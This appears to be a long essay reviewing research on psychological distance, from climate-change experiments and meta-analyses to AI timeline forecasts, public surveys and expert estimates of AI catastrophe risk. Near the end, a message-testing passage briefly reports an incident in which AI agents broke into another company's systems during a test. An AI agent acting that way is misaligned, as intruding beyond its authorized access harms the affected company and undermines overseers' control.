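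Distance could still reduce concern in other ways. People may care less about later harm however vividly they picture it, or assume that somebody will have solved the problem by then. A danger that seems unlikely is less worrying because it probably won't happen. *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* treats distance and abstraction as separate influences on feeling, with one meta-analysis for each. It proposes that they affect emotion differently, depending on whether the emotion arises from the details of a situation or from a more general judgment about it. If so, making a danger feel closer and describing it more concretely are different interventions, and the results of a campaign that does both won't show which one worked.

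Calderon and colleagues ask how such small effects on abstraction could produce the large effects on judgment and behavior reported in the older literature. Either distance changes judgment through something other than abstraction, or the reported effects on judgment are exaggerated too. The evidence on moral judgment is mixed. A 2008 paper reported that people condemn wrongdoing more harshly when it is distant, and a later team found the opposite. In four larger studies, *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* found no systematic effect of temporal distance but did find the 2008 effect for social distance. So the small effects on abstraction don't settle whether distance lowers concern, which researchers can test directly.

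## Whether feeling distant from climate change reduces action

By the spring of 2021, psychologists had measured how distant people felt from climate change, or tried to make it feel closer, in at least 84 studies. *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) collected these studies because their findings conflicted and researchers disagreed about how to measure distance. People who advise making climate change feel closer usually assume that most people see it as remote and that this keeps them from acting. Polls contradict the first assumption. The second is harder to judge because people who see climate change as distant do less about it, but researchers who try to make it feel closer have rarely gotten anyone to do more.

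### How distant people think it is

Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, concluded that most people see climate change as happening now and close by. They drew on 27 opinion polls, according to the University of New South Wales article *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). In a 2019 poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries, described by Grist, nearly 70 percent thought climate change posed a risk to their own country within the next 20 years, and 41 percent called it a very serious threat. Even in 1997, 48 percent of the people Gallup polled thought climate change had already begun.

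People who advise on climate communication often assume the opposite. A handbook for members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's panel of climate experts, says the public sees warming as remote from daily life. In another guide, Uenal (2022) calls climate change "inherently abstract, novel, and psychologically distant". When van Valkengoed and colleagues examined guides that recommend talking about local impacts, they found that only 6 percent mentioned how weak the evidence for this strategy was.

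Part of the error may come from a misreading of the British survey by Spence and colleagues. Van Valkengoed told Grist that more than half of the people interviewed expected climate change to affect their local area, but that other authors often cite the paper as finding the opposite. She also suggested that repeating the mistake could do harm, because people who believe nobody else is worried may do less themselves.

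Polls may still make climate change look closer than it feels. A person can agree that warming has begun but expect the serious damage to come decades later and in other countries. In a 2026 meta-analysis, 65 percent of participants rated their own climate risk below other people's, according to Dnevnik.hr's *Većina misli da se to događa nekome drugome*. Keller and colleagues also describe studies that gave people more freedom in how they answered. When asked for ten statements about climate change, many people volunteered that it felt far away, most often geographically. In another study, groups sorted and ranked pictures and linked climate change most strongly with distant, abstract ones, although pictures of local events stirred stronger emotions. Most people seem to say climate change is here when a pollster asks, but they often think of somewhere else first.

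### The correlation and the experiments

The best evidence on whether distance reduces action comes from two meta-analyses in *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026). One combined studies that measured how distant people felt, and the other combined experiments that tried to reduce that distance.

| | Correlational studies | Experiments |
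|---|---|---|
| Studies | 40 | 34 |
| Effect sizes | 82 | 84 |
| Participants | 36,305 | 57,855 |
| Average r | -0.24 | 0.03 |
| Shared variance (r squared) | about 6% | about 0.1% |
| Size of the equivalent d | 0.49 | 0.06 |

The signs differ only because the researchers compared different things. In the correlational studies, people who felt more distant did less, so r is negative. In the experiments, a positive r means that people did more after an attempt to make climate change feel closer. Both results are in the direction the distance explanation predicts, but the correlational one is eight times as large. The experimental effect is a d of 0.06, which means that only about 52 percent of the people who received the closer message would do more than the average person who did not.

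Selective publication does not seem to explain either figure. Langlais and colleagues preregistered both analyses, and their checks for publication bias confirmed the results. But the results varied a lot around these averages. The correlation was stronger for actions that limit climate change than for actions that prepare for it, and it depended on which scale the researchers used. Among individual experiments, Keller and colleagues cite one from 2017 in which reducing distance increased support for climate action, one from 2018 in which it reduced support, and one from 2019 in which it made no difference.

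Van Valkengoed and her coauthors had counted results instead of averaging them. More than 80 percent of the 30 experiments they reviewed found no evidence that the strategy worked. A count like this can mislead, because small experiments usually miss small effects. A researcher would need about 8,700 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an r of 0.03. The pooled estimate avoids this problem and suggests that there may be some effect, but a tiny one on average.

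*Climate Change From a Distance* (Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2019) reports mixed results. In a survey of just over 200 Australians, people who felt more distant from climate change were less willing to make personal sacrifices for the environment, but in a second Australian survey of similar size, distance did not predict this willingness. The researchers then tried to change both distance and abstraction in an experiment with 319 people, but neither attempt increased pro-environmental behavior such as donating. If anything, people engaged more when climate change seemed further off in time. Distance and abstraction were also unrelated in all three studies, which fits the results of the large replication of construal level theory.

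### How belief could produce the correlation

Someone who thinks climate change is a hoax will say that it won't affect their town, their family or the next ten years, and will see no reason to fly less. Their disbelief causes both the sense of distance and the inaction, so a message about local flooding would not lead them to act unless it also convinced them that the threat is real.

This could, in principle, account for the whole correlation. Suppose that belief in the threat correlates at -0.5 with distance and at 0.5 with action, and that distance has no effect on action. Distance and action will then correlate at -0.5 × 0.5, or -0.25, which is almost exactly what Langlais and colleagues found. Both starting correlations are invented, but they are not implausible for attitudes that people report in the same questionnaire.

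The way researchers measure distance makes the problem worse, because some of the questions are about belief in climate change. According to Wang and colleagues, five of Spence and colleagues' ten items were about hypothetical distance, and a person who doubts that climate change is real will score as distant on those. Spence and colleagues analyzed the dimensions separately, but more than half of the 25 correlational questionnaire studies that Keller and colleagues reviewed combined several into one score.

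Other survey items are ambiguous. Wang and colleagues used the item "Climate change will not change my life, or my family's lives anytime soon". A person could agree because they expect the harm to come late, to fall on other people, or not to happen at all. Keller and colleagues point out a different problem with asking whether the impacts are mostly nearby or mostly far away. Someone who expects impacts both at home and abroad feels close to climate change but may deny that the impacts are mostly nearby.

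Spence and colleagues found that people in Britain who felt closer to climate change were more concerned about it and more prepared to save energy. But people who thought it would affect developing countries were also more prepared to act, even though those countries are socially distant from Britain. This second result is odd if distance discourages action. Belief in the threat would explain both results, since a person who takes climate change seriously will probably expect damage at home and in poorer countries.

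Cause and effect could also be reversed, with action making climate change feel closer. Kris De Meyer, a neuroscience researcher at King's College London, told Grist that people usually act first and then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. A household that has just paid for solar panels, for example, has a motive to see climate change as close. Fear might instead make it feel more distant. In one interview study that Keller and colleagues describe, people sometimes deliberately distanced themselves from climate change because its consequences were overwhelming, so their distance came from worry rather than a lack of it.

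### How weak messages could hide an effect

Random assignment rules out prior belief as an explanation for the near-zero experimental result. But many of these experiments may barely have changed how distant people felt, so the result may not be strong evidence that distance doesn't matter.

Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024), in *Going the distance*, say that attempts to reduce the perceived distance of climate change often fail to reduce it much. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues, in *Whose house is on fire*, found that describing climate change as closer in time or socially closer had inconsistent effects on how distant it seemed. However, in a 2020 replication listed in FORRT's *Does reduced psychological distance increase climate engagement*, Yang and colleagues changed how distant climate change seemed to people in both samples, though this did not affect how abstractly they thought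 about it.

Distance could affect action as much as the surveys suggest despite the gap between the two meta-analyses, because the experiments' messages may have made climate change feel only slightly closer. Suppose the correlation is entirely causal, so that making climate change feel one standard deviation closer raises action by 0.24 standard deviations. A message that makes it feel only a quarter of a standard deviation closer would then raise action by 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06 standard deviations, which is the average effect in the experiments.

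Whether the assumptions hold depends on how much the messages changed people's sense of distance, which varied widely between studies. The experiments are good evidence that the messages researchers have tried do little, but weaker evidence that distance has no influence. The difference matters a great deal to a psychologist trying to explain inaction, but hardly at all to someone planning a climate campaign.

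A short text may do little to make climate change feel closer, for at least two reasons. First, many people may already think it is close, which would also mean that distance isn't what stops them from acting. Second, felt distance may be a settled belief. Keller and colleagues note that surveys treat distance as fairly stable, while experiments treat it as a passing state that can change within one session. Construal level theory was originally about passing states. A resident of a dry inland town who has thought for twenty years that climate change is a problem for the coast may not change their mind after reading two paragraphs.

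### Clicking for trees

A much larger experiment compared reducing distance with other ways of encouraging climate action. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions that experts had proposed, or to a control group that read a literary passage. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy and willingness to share climate information on social media. Finally, participants could earn real trees by doing a dull task, finding numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each page they finished paid for one tree, up to eight.

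Reducing psychological distance raised belief in climate change more than any other intervention, by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (the researchers put a 94 percent probability on a value between 1.6 and 2.9). One of the statements used to measure belief was "Climate change poses a serious threat to humanity", so the score partly reflects concern as well as acceptance of the science. The gain was small, but average belief was already about 86 without any intervention, which left little room for an increase.

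None of the 11 interventions led people to plant more trees than the control group. Four of them, including reducing distance, appeared to lower the number. These four also took the longest to complete, so people may have had less patience left for the task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent on the intervention in an exploratory analysis, five interventions increased tree planting, but reducing distance was not among them.

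*Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* interprets the tournament more favorably, citing the effect on belief as support for bringing climate change closer. It also counts writing a letter to a member of a future generation as a way to reduce social distance. The letter raised policy support by 2.6 points, more than any other intervention. But writing to a child may work by creating a sense of obligation, without making climate change feel closer. The letter was also another of the four interventions that appeared to reduce tree planting. The favorable results all come from questions that people could answer without giving anything up.

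### Physical effort for the climate

In one notable study, reducing psychological distance did increase effortful behavior. Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, tested 3,055 people in Bulgaria, Greece, Nigeria, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Many of these researchers had also worked on the tournament, and they too compared 11 interventions suggested by experts with a control group that received none. Participants then chose whether to exert 50 to 95 percent of their maximum physical effort to reduce carbon emissions. The researchers compared these choices with effort to relieve hunger, a closely matched cause.

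People who had seen no intervention were less willing to work for the climate than for the hungry. Two interventions consistently increased effort for the climate. The most effective of all, according to the University of Birmingham's *Tie climate action to protecting a way of life to increase motivation*, reduced psychological distance, for instance by telling participants how climate change affected them locally. The other presented climate action as patriotic and as a way to protect participants' way of life. Psychologists call this a system justification message because it appeals to people's wish to defend their society.

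This is better evidence about behavior than a survey of intentions, since people had to exert effort to act on their choices. It is also hard to reconcile with the tree results. The length of the interventions may explain part of the conflict, because the tree task required time and the other task required exertion. But of the two messages that succeeded in the effort task, only the system justification message also increased tree planting in the tournament after adjusting for time. Reducing distance still did not. The two experiments therefore agree fairly well about patriotism but not about distance.

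The effort study was also much smaller than the tournament. If its 3,055 participants were split evenly into 12 groups, each group had about 255 people, including only about seven of the 85 participants in Greece. With 11 interventions, one or two might do well by chance. Cutler and colleagues found the same pattern across several measures and control analyses, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the measures came from the same people. Another team would have to replicate the result before it deserved as much weight as the tournament's.

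The participants most willing to work for the climate also tended to believe in climate change and support policies against it. *Boosting climate motivation with psychological interventions*, the researchers' own account, defines this belief as the view that climate change is real and caused by humans. For belief to produce the survey correlation, it would have to be linked to action, as it was here.

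### Closer in several ways at once

Langlais and colleagues found an average effect near zero in their meta-analysis, but they do not advise communicators to ignore distance. Experiments that tried to change several dimensions of distance had a stronger effect than those that tried to change only one. For example, a message might say that heat waves are already killing people in the reader's own city, which makes the danger seem closer in time and space and more certain. The team's exploratory analyses suggested that, under the best conditions, such methods could raise personal intentions by more than r = 0.10.

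Langlais and colleagues' own 2024 experiment is consistent with this. They tested a new method that combined several ways of bringing climate change closer, and found that it reduced perceived distance and raised engagement when they tied it to people's personal experience. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, another recent study, also supports using detailed, personal scenarios. Six interventions increased people's intentions to act, and all six involved thinking about the future. The most effective asked participants to imagine themselves suffering a harm from climate change that could still be prevented.

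An r of 0.10 would still be a small effect, and intentions are easier to change than behavior. Langlais and colleagues accept this and recommend combining such messages with methods that target behavior directly, so that people act on their intentions.

A combined message is also especially likely to make the threat seem worse as well as closer, and if it argues that the threat is certain, it is trying to change what people believe. Imagining a preventable harm could work because the person realizes that prevention is possible. To isolate the effect of distance, a researcher would have to describe equally likely and equally preventable damage to two groups, changing only where, when and to whom it happens.

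## Whether short forecasts make AI catastrophe feel near

Researchers who want climate change to feel closer have to find closer examples of it, such as a flood in the reader's own town, whereas with AI they can change the forecast date. Expert forecasts of human-level AI range from the early 2030s to the next century, so researchers can truthfully cite an early date or a late one. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in 2024, using job loss as the threat, and found that earlier dates generally did not make people more worried. The implications for catastrophe depend on why the dates had so little effect and how soon people already expected advanced AI.

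### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks a milestone called the automated coder. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date, which he thinks is as likely to be too early as too late, from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had seen AI models handle longer programming tasks sooner than they expected.

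In a later update, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly and reported that three ways of estimating the date gave similar results. The three methods are based on the length of task that models can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The same few people chose the inputs for all three, which makes the agreement less reassuring, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views.

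Other forecasters expect a longer wait, though for a more demanding milestone. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters, people with strong prediction records. The survey defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a commercial AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore only about 40 percent (80 percent times 50 percent), though people often quote the 2050 date without the condition.

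Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, falls in between, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The table also includes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which *When Will AI Transform Society?* cites.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2030 |
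| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI, by its own four conditions | 2033 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI as the panel defines it | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI as the panel defines it | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |

The last two rows come from the same survey. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 69 years, so question wording may also explain some of the disagreement between forecasters.

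None of these dates is for a catastrophe. An automated coder could arrive in 2028 and lead to disaster within a year, decades later, or not at all. Someone who hears a short timeline will feel that catastrophe is near only if they believe both the date and the claim that catastrophe would follow. Whether it would follow is a separate dispute among experts.

### What the public expects

The Swedish survey is unusual because it covered loss of control as well as capability. Between June and October 2024, 1,026 adults said whether AI would lead to each of several developments and, if so, when. The table groups their answers into longer periods.

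| Development | Within 10 years | 11–20 years | Over 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 21.2% | 4.1% | 17.4% |
| Major rise in unemployment | 27.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 59.1% |
| AI doing all jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 9.5% | 13.7% | 10.8% | 66.1% |

Among Swedes who expected each outcome to happen, uncontrollable superintelligence seemed further off than mass unemployment. But two-thirds did not expect uncontrollable superintelligence at all, so for them its distance was hypothetical rather than temporal. A forecast that moves superintelligence from 2050 to 2030 gives these people no reason to worry unless it also persuades them that it will happen.

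The question probably exaggerates respondents' disbelief. They could answer only that AI would or would not lead to the development, and the researchers counted every "would not" as "never". Someone who saw a 30 percent chance of losing control of AI would reasonably have answered that it would not happen. Also, only a quarter of the people invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

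Surveys suggest that Americans expect advanced AI much sooner. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* found that in 2023 the median respondent expected AGI in two years and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The Future of Life Institute's later survey, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, found that 49 percent expected expert-level AI within two years and 49 percent expected superhuman AI within five. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but its results are close to those of the earlier survey.

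Few Americans probably hold these dates firmly. The Sentience Institute did not define its terms, and it is hard to see how AI could be generally intelligent three years before it reached human level. The public gave a much later date when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the more technical question of when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. In May 2026 the best measured model already managed tasks of just over three hours. At Kokotajlo's estimated pace of one doubling every four months, models would reach eight hours about half a year later.

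Respondents in the two American surveys may also have said "two years" when they just meant "soon". The median respondent in 2023 expected AGI by about 2025, and a later group still expected expert-level AI in two years. If people give about the same number of years whenever they are asked, their answers may reflect a feeling that AI is near more than an estimate of when it will arrive. The questions differed, though, so this evidence is only suggestive.

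Some effects of AI already seem close to many people. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that American workers on average see a 20 percent chance of losing their jobs to generative AI within two years. So a researcher who tells workers that AI will soon threaten jobs may not be telling them anything new.

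### The Menon and Zhang experiment

Menon, at the University of California, Merced, and Zhang, at Syracuse University, surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They randomly assigned each person to a control group that received no timeline or to one of three groups that read a vignette. In every vignette, experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The vignettes differed only in the predicted date of this "transformative AI": 2026, 2030 or 2060.

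Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They rated their worry about losing work and their support for policies such as limits on automation, job retraining and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports in its abstract that shorter timelines generally raised neither concern about job loss nor support for any of the policies. If temporal distance lowers concern, the people who read about 2026 should have been the most worried. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three vignette groups, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences.

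UC Merced's news release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is less consistent. It first reports that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs, but later that people who read that breakthroughs were imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates. The abstract supports the second claim. The release adds that only the 2060 vignette significantly raised worry about job loss.

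It would be easy to conclude that a distant date is more frightening than a near one. That doesn't follow, because one result can be statistically significant and another not when the two are almost the same size. Suppose that each group had 610 people, that the 2060 vignette raised worry by d = 0.12 compared with the control group, and that the 2026 vignette raised it by 0.09. Only the 2060 effect would pass the usual test, but a difference of 0.03 between the vignettes could easily be chance. (These effects are invented, to show the problem.)

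### Why the earlier dates had little effect

The most likely explanation is that people did not believe the short forecasts. In March 2024, the vignette gave 2026, less than three years away, as the date by which AI might replace nurses and teachers. Menon and Zhang suggested that 2060 may have raised worry because it seemed more credible. They did not test how credible people found the forecasts, so this is a guess, but another of their results supports it. The dates in the vignette had little effect on when participants expected jobs to disappear. If someone reads "2026" and still expects to lose their job in 2045, if ever, the forecast has not made the threat feel any closer. Many of the climate experiments may have had the same weakness.

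Perhaps people did take in the dates but don't worry more about a threat when it is nearer. The pooled result fits this explanation, since reading that experts foresaw mass job loss raised concern somewhat, whatever the predicted year. But showing this would require people who accepted the earlier date and were no more worried by it, and the experiment doesn't seem to have produced many of them.

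The effect may also have been too small to find. With four groups of about 610 people each, a comparison of two groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a d of 0.16. Climate experiments that tried to reduce distance had an average effect of 0.06, and detecting that reliably would take about 4,350 people in each group. Menon and Zhang's results are therefore good evidence against a large effect of dates on worry, but little evidence for or against an effect as small as the one climate researchers have found. The pooled comparison could detect slightly smaller effects because it included all participants, which may be part of the reason it found one.

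The forecast dates' lack of effect does not easily explain the policy results, because policy support did not change even though concern rose in the pooled data. Zhang had already published a 2022 paper subtitled "Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences". *AI labor politics*, a later paper on how AI affects workers' political views, lists both studies among several that found no popular revolt against automation, but it also cites evidence that the spread of industrial robots increased support for the far right. People's views on universal basic income probably depend on their views on taxes and welfare, which a paragraph about AI is unlikely to change.

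### From job loss to catastrophe

Losing a job differs from dying in a catastrophe in ways that affect how much the date matters. A person who was 50 in 2024 will be 86 in 2060 and has little reason to fear for their own job by then. An extinction in 2060 would still kill their children and perhaps them. People also know what unemployment is like and that most people recover from it. The date might matter more for extinction, because most people would lose more years of life if it came earlier, or it might matter less, if people find any date for extinction unbelievable.

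The experiment also predates the events of 2026. People who have since watched AI companies call for a slowdown might find a 2030 date much easier to believe than participants did in March 2024, or they might have stopped paying attention to dates. Menon and Zhang surveyed each person only once, so their data can't show how a person's expectations change over time.

Newer studies don't fill the gap. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered an experiment with a planned 1,500 participants. Some watch a video about technology replacing workers and others watch one about technology making workers more productive, but the experiment doesn't vary forecast dates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk about catastrophic risk. Their median estimate of the risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from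 50 to 70 percent after the talk. But everyone heard the same talk, so the survey can't show whether a different timeline would have changed the result, and people who choose to attend such a talk are not typical.

A direct test would vary only the predicted year of the catastrophe and then ask people which year they believed. Without that question, another null result could mean either that people ignored the date or that they believed it but stayed calm.

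### Forecast dates and felt dates

Someone might believe a forecast and still feel calm. Their forecast date, the year they would give if asked, may differ from their felt date, which is how soon the event seems when they think about their own life. They might tell a pollster that superhuman AI will arrive in 2030 and then take out a 30-year mortgage without seeing any conflict. The forecast may still be sincere, since they will need somewhere to live if it is wrong. But if they also feel no alarm, ordinary discounting is a poor explanation, because a rate of 3 percent a year reduces the weight of a harm four years away by only about 11 percent.

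Stories may be better than forecast dates at making a risk feel close. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people spend about six minutes writing, with an AI model's help, about their own lives as if some event had happened. In one experiment, 1,007 people imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training. In the other, 894 people imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting daily life.

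The risks felt closer to these participants than to people who had read a ready-made story, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Both differences are more than twice the smallest effect on worry that Menon and Zhang could reliably have detected. Support for related policies rose by 0.54 for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, so feeling closer to a risk did not reliably bring a large change in policy support.

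The satellite experiment is more convincing because its ready-made story also described a satellite attack. The ready-made story in the science experiment was about a girl whose cancer had been cured, so the two groups' stories differed in topic as well as in whether they were personal. Closeness here means how much the risk seemed to affect the person's own life, not only how soon it might happen. The method might also work less well for AI, which was constantly in the news in 2026. In the science experiment, closeness rose by 0.55 among people who knew little about the subject and by 0.16 among the rest. The Harvard talk also changed estimates least among people who already knew the topic.

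A catastrophe that feels very near could discourage action. Avery Goods, a doctoral student in political science at the University of Michigan, found that people with an apocalyptic mindset were less motivated to vote and participated less in other political activities. This is a correlation, so it may instead be that people who have given up on politics are drawn to apocalyptic beliefs. But it makes sense that someone who thinks the world has two years left, and cannot see what would save it, would see little point in writing to a senator.

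### When a date passes

Even forecasters with excellent judgment who publish short timelines will sometimes see the date pass without the event. A well-judged median of 2028 means there is an even chance that the event will not have happened by then, but the public may take the median as a firm prediction.

A careful listener would lose some trust in a forecaster after a missed date, and how much depends on what they thought before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they consider a forecaster equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist. The event has a 60 percent chance of happening by a date that a reliable forecaster names, and a 10 percent chance by one that an alarmist names. If one date passes without the event, the listener's probability that the forecaster is reliable should fall from 50 percent to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31 percent. A second, independent miss would lower it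 to about 16 percent. By then, another early date would do little to change when the listener expects the event, let alone how near it feels.

*AI 2027* runs this risk because of its title. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Lifland explained that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. He also said that a detailed scenario is more useful to think through than a vague one, but less likely to come true. By the AI Futures Project's own grading, events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. That is a good record for such a specific forecast, but people who know only the title may still count it as a failure when 2028 begins.

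Revisions could also make forecasters look unreliable. In 2020, Metaculus's median forecast put AGI 50 years away. By February 2026, the median was 2033, although it had moved two years later during the final year of that period. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in the first months of 2026. Each change may have been a sensible response to new evidence, but someone who sees only the headlines may conclude that nobody knows when AGI will arrive and that it is safe to ignore all the forecasts.

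The AI Futures Project now assumes in its forecasts that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow development, a predicted date can pass without showing that the forecast was wrong. But the public is more likely to remember the year than the assumption, so if a campaign used short timelines to win a slowdown, its success could make its warnings look like a false alarm.

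Events that have already happened avoid this problem, because people don't have to believe a prediction to accept them. A message-testing firm first tried to convince people of catastrophic risk by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that the argument was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the next round, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, and reported a sizable persuasive effect. News coverage of the incident had grown between the two rounds, which may explain part of the effect.

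## Uncertainty and expert disagreement about whether catastrophe will happen

Many people who are unmoved by warnings of AI catastrophe doubt that it will happen at all. Whether they are making a mistake depends on what kind of doubt they have and on what experts have told them.

### Improbable, uncertain and unreal

Suppose three people dismiss the same warning about AI. Ana has followed the arguments and puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent. Ben can't tell whether the chance is 1 percent or 19 percent. Carla tells a pollster 5 percent, but the idea feels like a film plot to her and she ignores it when she makes decisions. A questionnaire on psychological distance might well score all three as distant.

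Ana may be reasonable. The standard rule in decision theory is to multiply how bad an outcome would be by its probability. A 5 percent chance of a flood that would kill 1,000 people then counts as much as the certain loss of 50. At Ana's estimate of 1 percent, it counts as much as the certain loss of 10. If her estimate is wrong, she has made a bad forecast, and better evidence could correct it.

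Ben is like someone drawing from an urn of 100 balls who knows only that either 1 or 19 of them are black, with equal chances. His chance of drawing a black ball is 10 percent, the same as if exactly 10 were black. Not knowing the probability is therefore no reason to treat it as zero, though it gives him a reason to learn more about the urn before he draws, if he has time.

Only Carla's reaction is a psychological distortion, because it conflicts with her own estimate. By the same rule, a 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent to the certain loss of 400 million, yet she treats it as nothing. To detect this distortion, researchers have to measure people's probability estimates as well as their concern. If people who say 20 percent are no more concerned than those who say 1 percent, their concern doesn't reflect their estimates. Abstract thinking is an unlikely cause,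 since the large replication of construal level theory found almost no effect of likelihood on abstraction.

### A consensus that people underestimate

Between 97 and 99.9 percent of the peer-reviewed literature agrees that human activity is changing the climate, according to *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). Public estimates of this agreement are often much lower. In recent data from six European countries, they ranged from 65 percent in the United Kingdom to 71 percent in Ireland.

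The gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed in 2015, explains why this might matter. In the model, perceived scientific consensus is a "gateway" to other beliefs. When people hear that nearly all climate scientists agree, they raise their estimate of the consensus, which makes them more convinced that climate change is real and caused by humans, and more worried about it. These changes increase their support for climate policy.

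The 27-country experiment randomly assigned 10,527 people to a control text, a message about the 97 percent consensus, or a longer message adding that 88 percent of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. The 97 percent message had these effects compared with the control text:

| Outcome | d (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Perceived scientific consensus | 0.47 (0.41 to 0.52) |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15) |
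| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.12) |
| Worry | 0.05 (-0.01 to 0.10) |
| Support for public action | 0.02 (-0.03 to 0.08) |

People readily corrected their estimate of what scientists think, but this had little effect on their worry and no clear effect on their support for action. The researchers did not test the full chain of the gateway model, because they had not measured all the beliefs beforehand. Correcting the estimate may still have small indirect effects on policy support, as some American studies have found.

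The participants also had limited room to change, because they already put the consensus at 85 percent on average before reading anything. They came from social media, and 68 percent had a university degree. The message corrected estimates most among people on the political right and people with little trust in climate scientists, whose initial estimates were less accurate. This is encouraging for climate communicators, who have worried that such messages would backfire with those groups.

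Adding the 88 percent figure did not increase worry or policy support. People's guesses were already close, at 84 percent. The researchers also suggested that 88 percent may not be high enough to convince people, since earlier studies found that even a little perceived dissent among scientists can weaken a consensus message. Expert agreement about the risk of AI catastrophe is nowhere near 88 percent.

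### What AI experts estimate

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. When AI Impacts combined three wordings of the question, 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

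Only about 10 percent of those invited to the AI Impacts survey took part, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to do so. On the other hand, AI Impacts thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences it sampled from. The answers also predate the events of 2026.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. This helps to separate real disagreement from misunderstanding. Assuming no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years. Assuming practical, cost-effective measures, five stayed above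 10 percent and all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

The Delphi panel was judging a much milder kind of catastrophe than the AI Impacts respondents were, although its numbers sound more alarming. A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. The table shows how much estimates depend on the event and the deadline.

| Source | Event | Deadline | Probability |
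|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Extinction or similar loss of human power | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, cited by Saeri and colleagues | Extinction from AI | 2100 | About 3% |
| Forecasting tournaments, cited by Saeri and colleagues | Stricter catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
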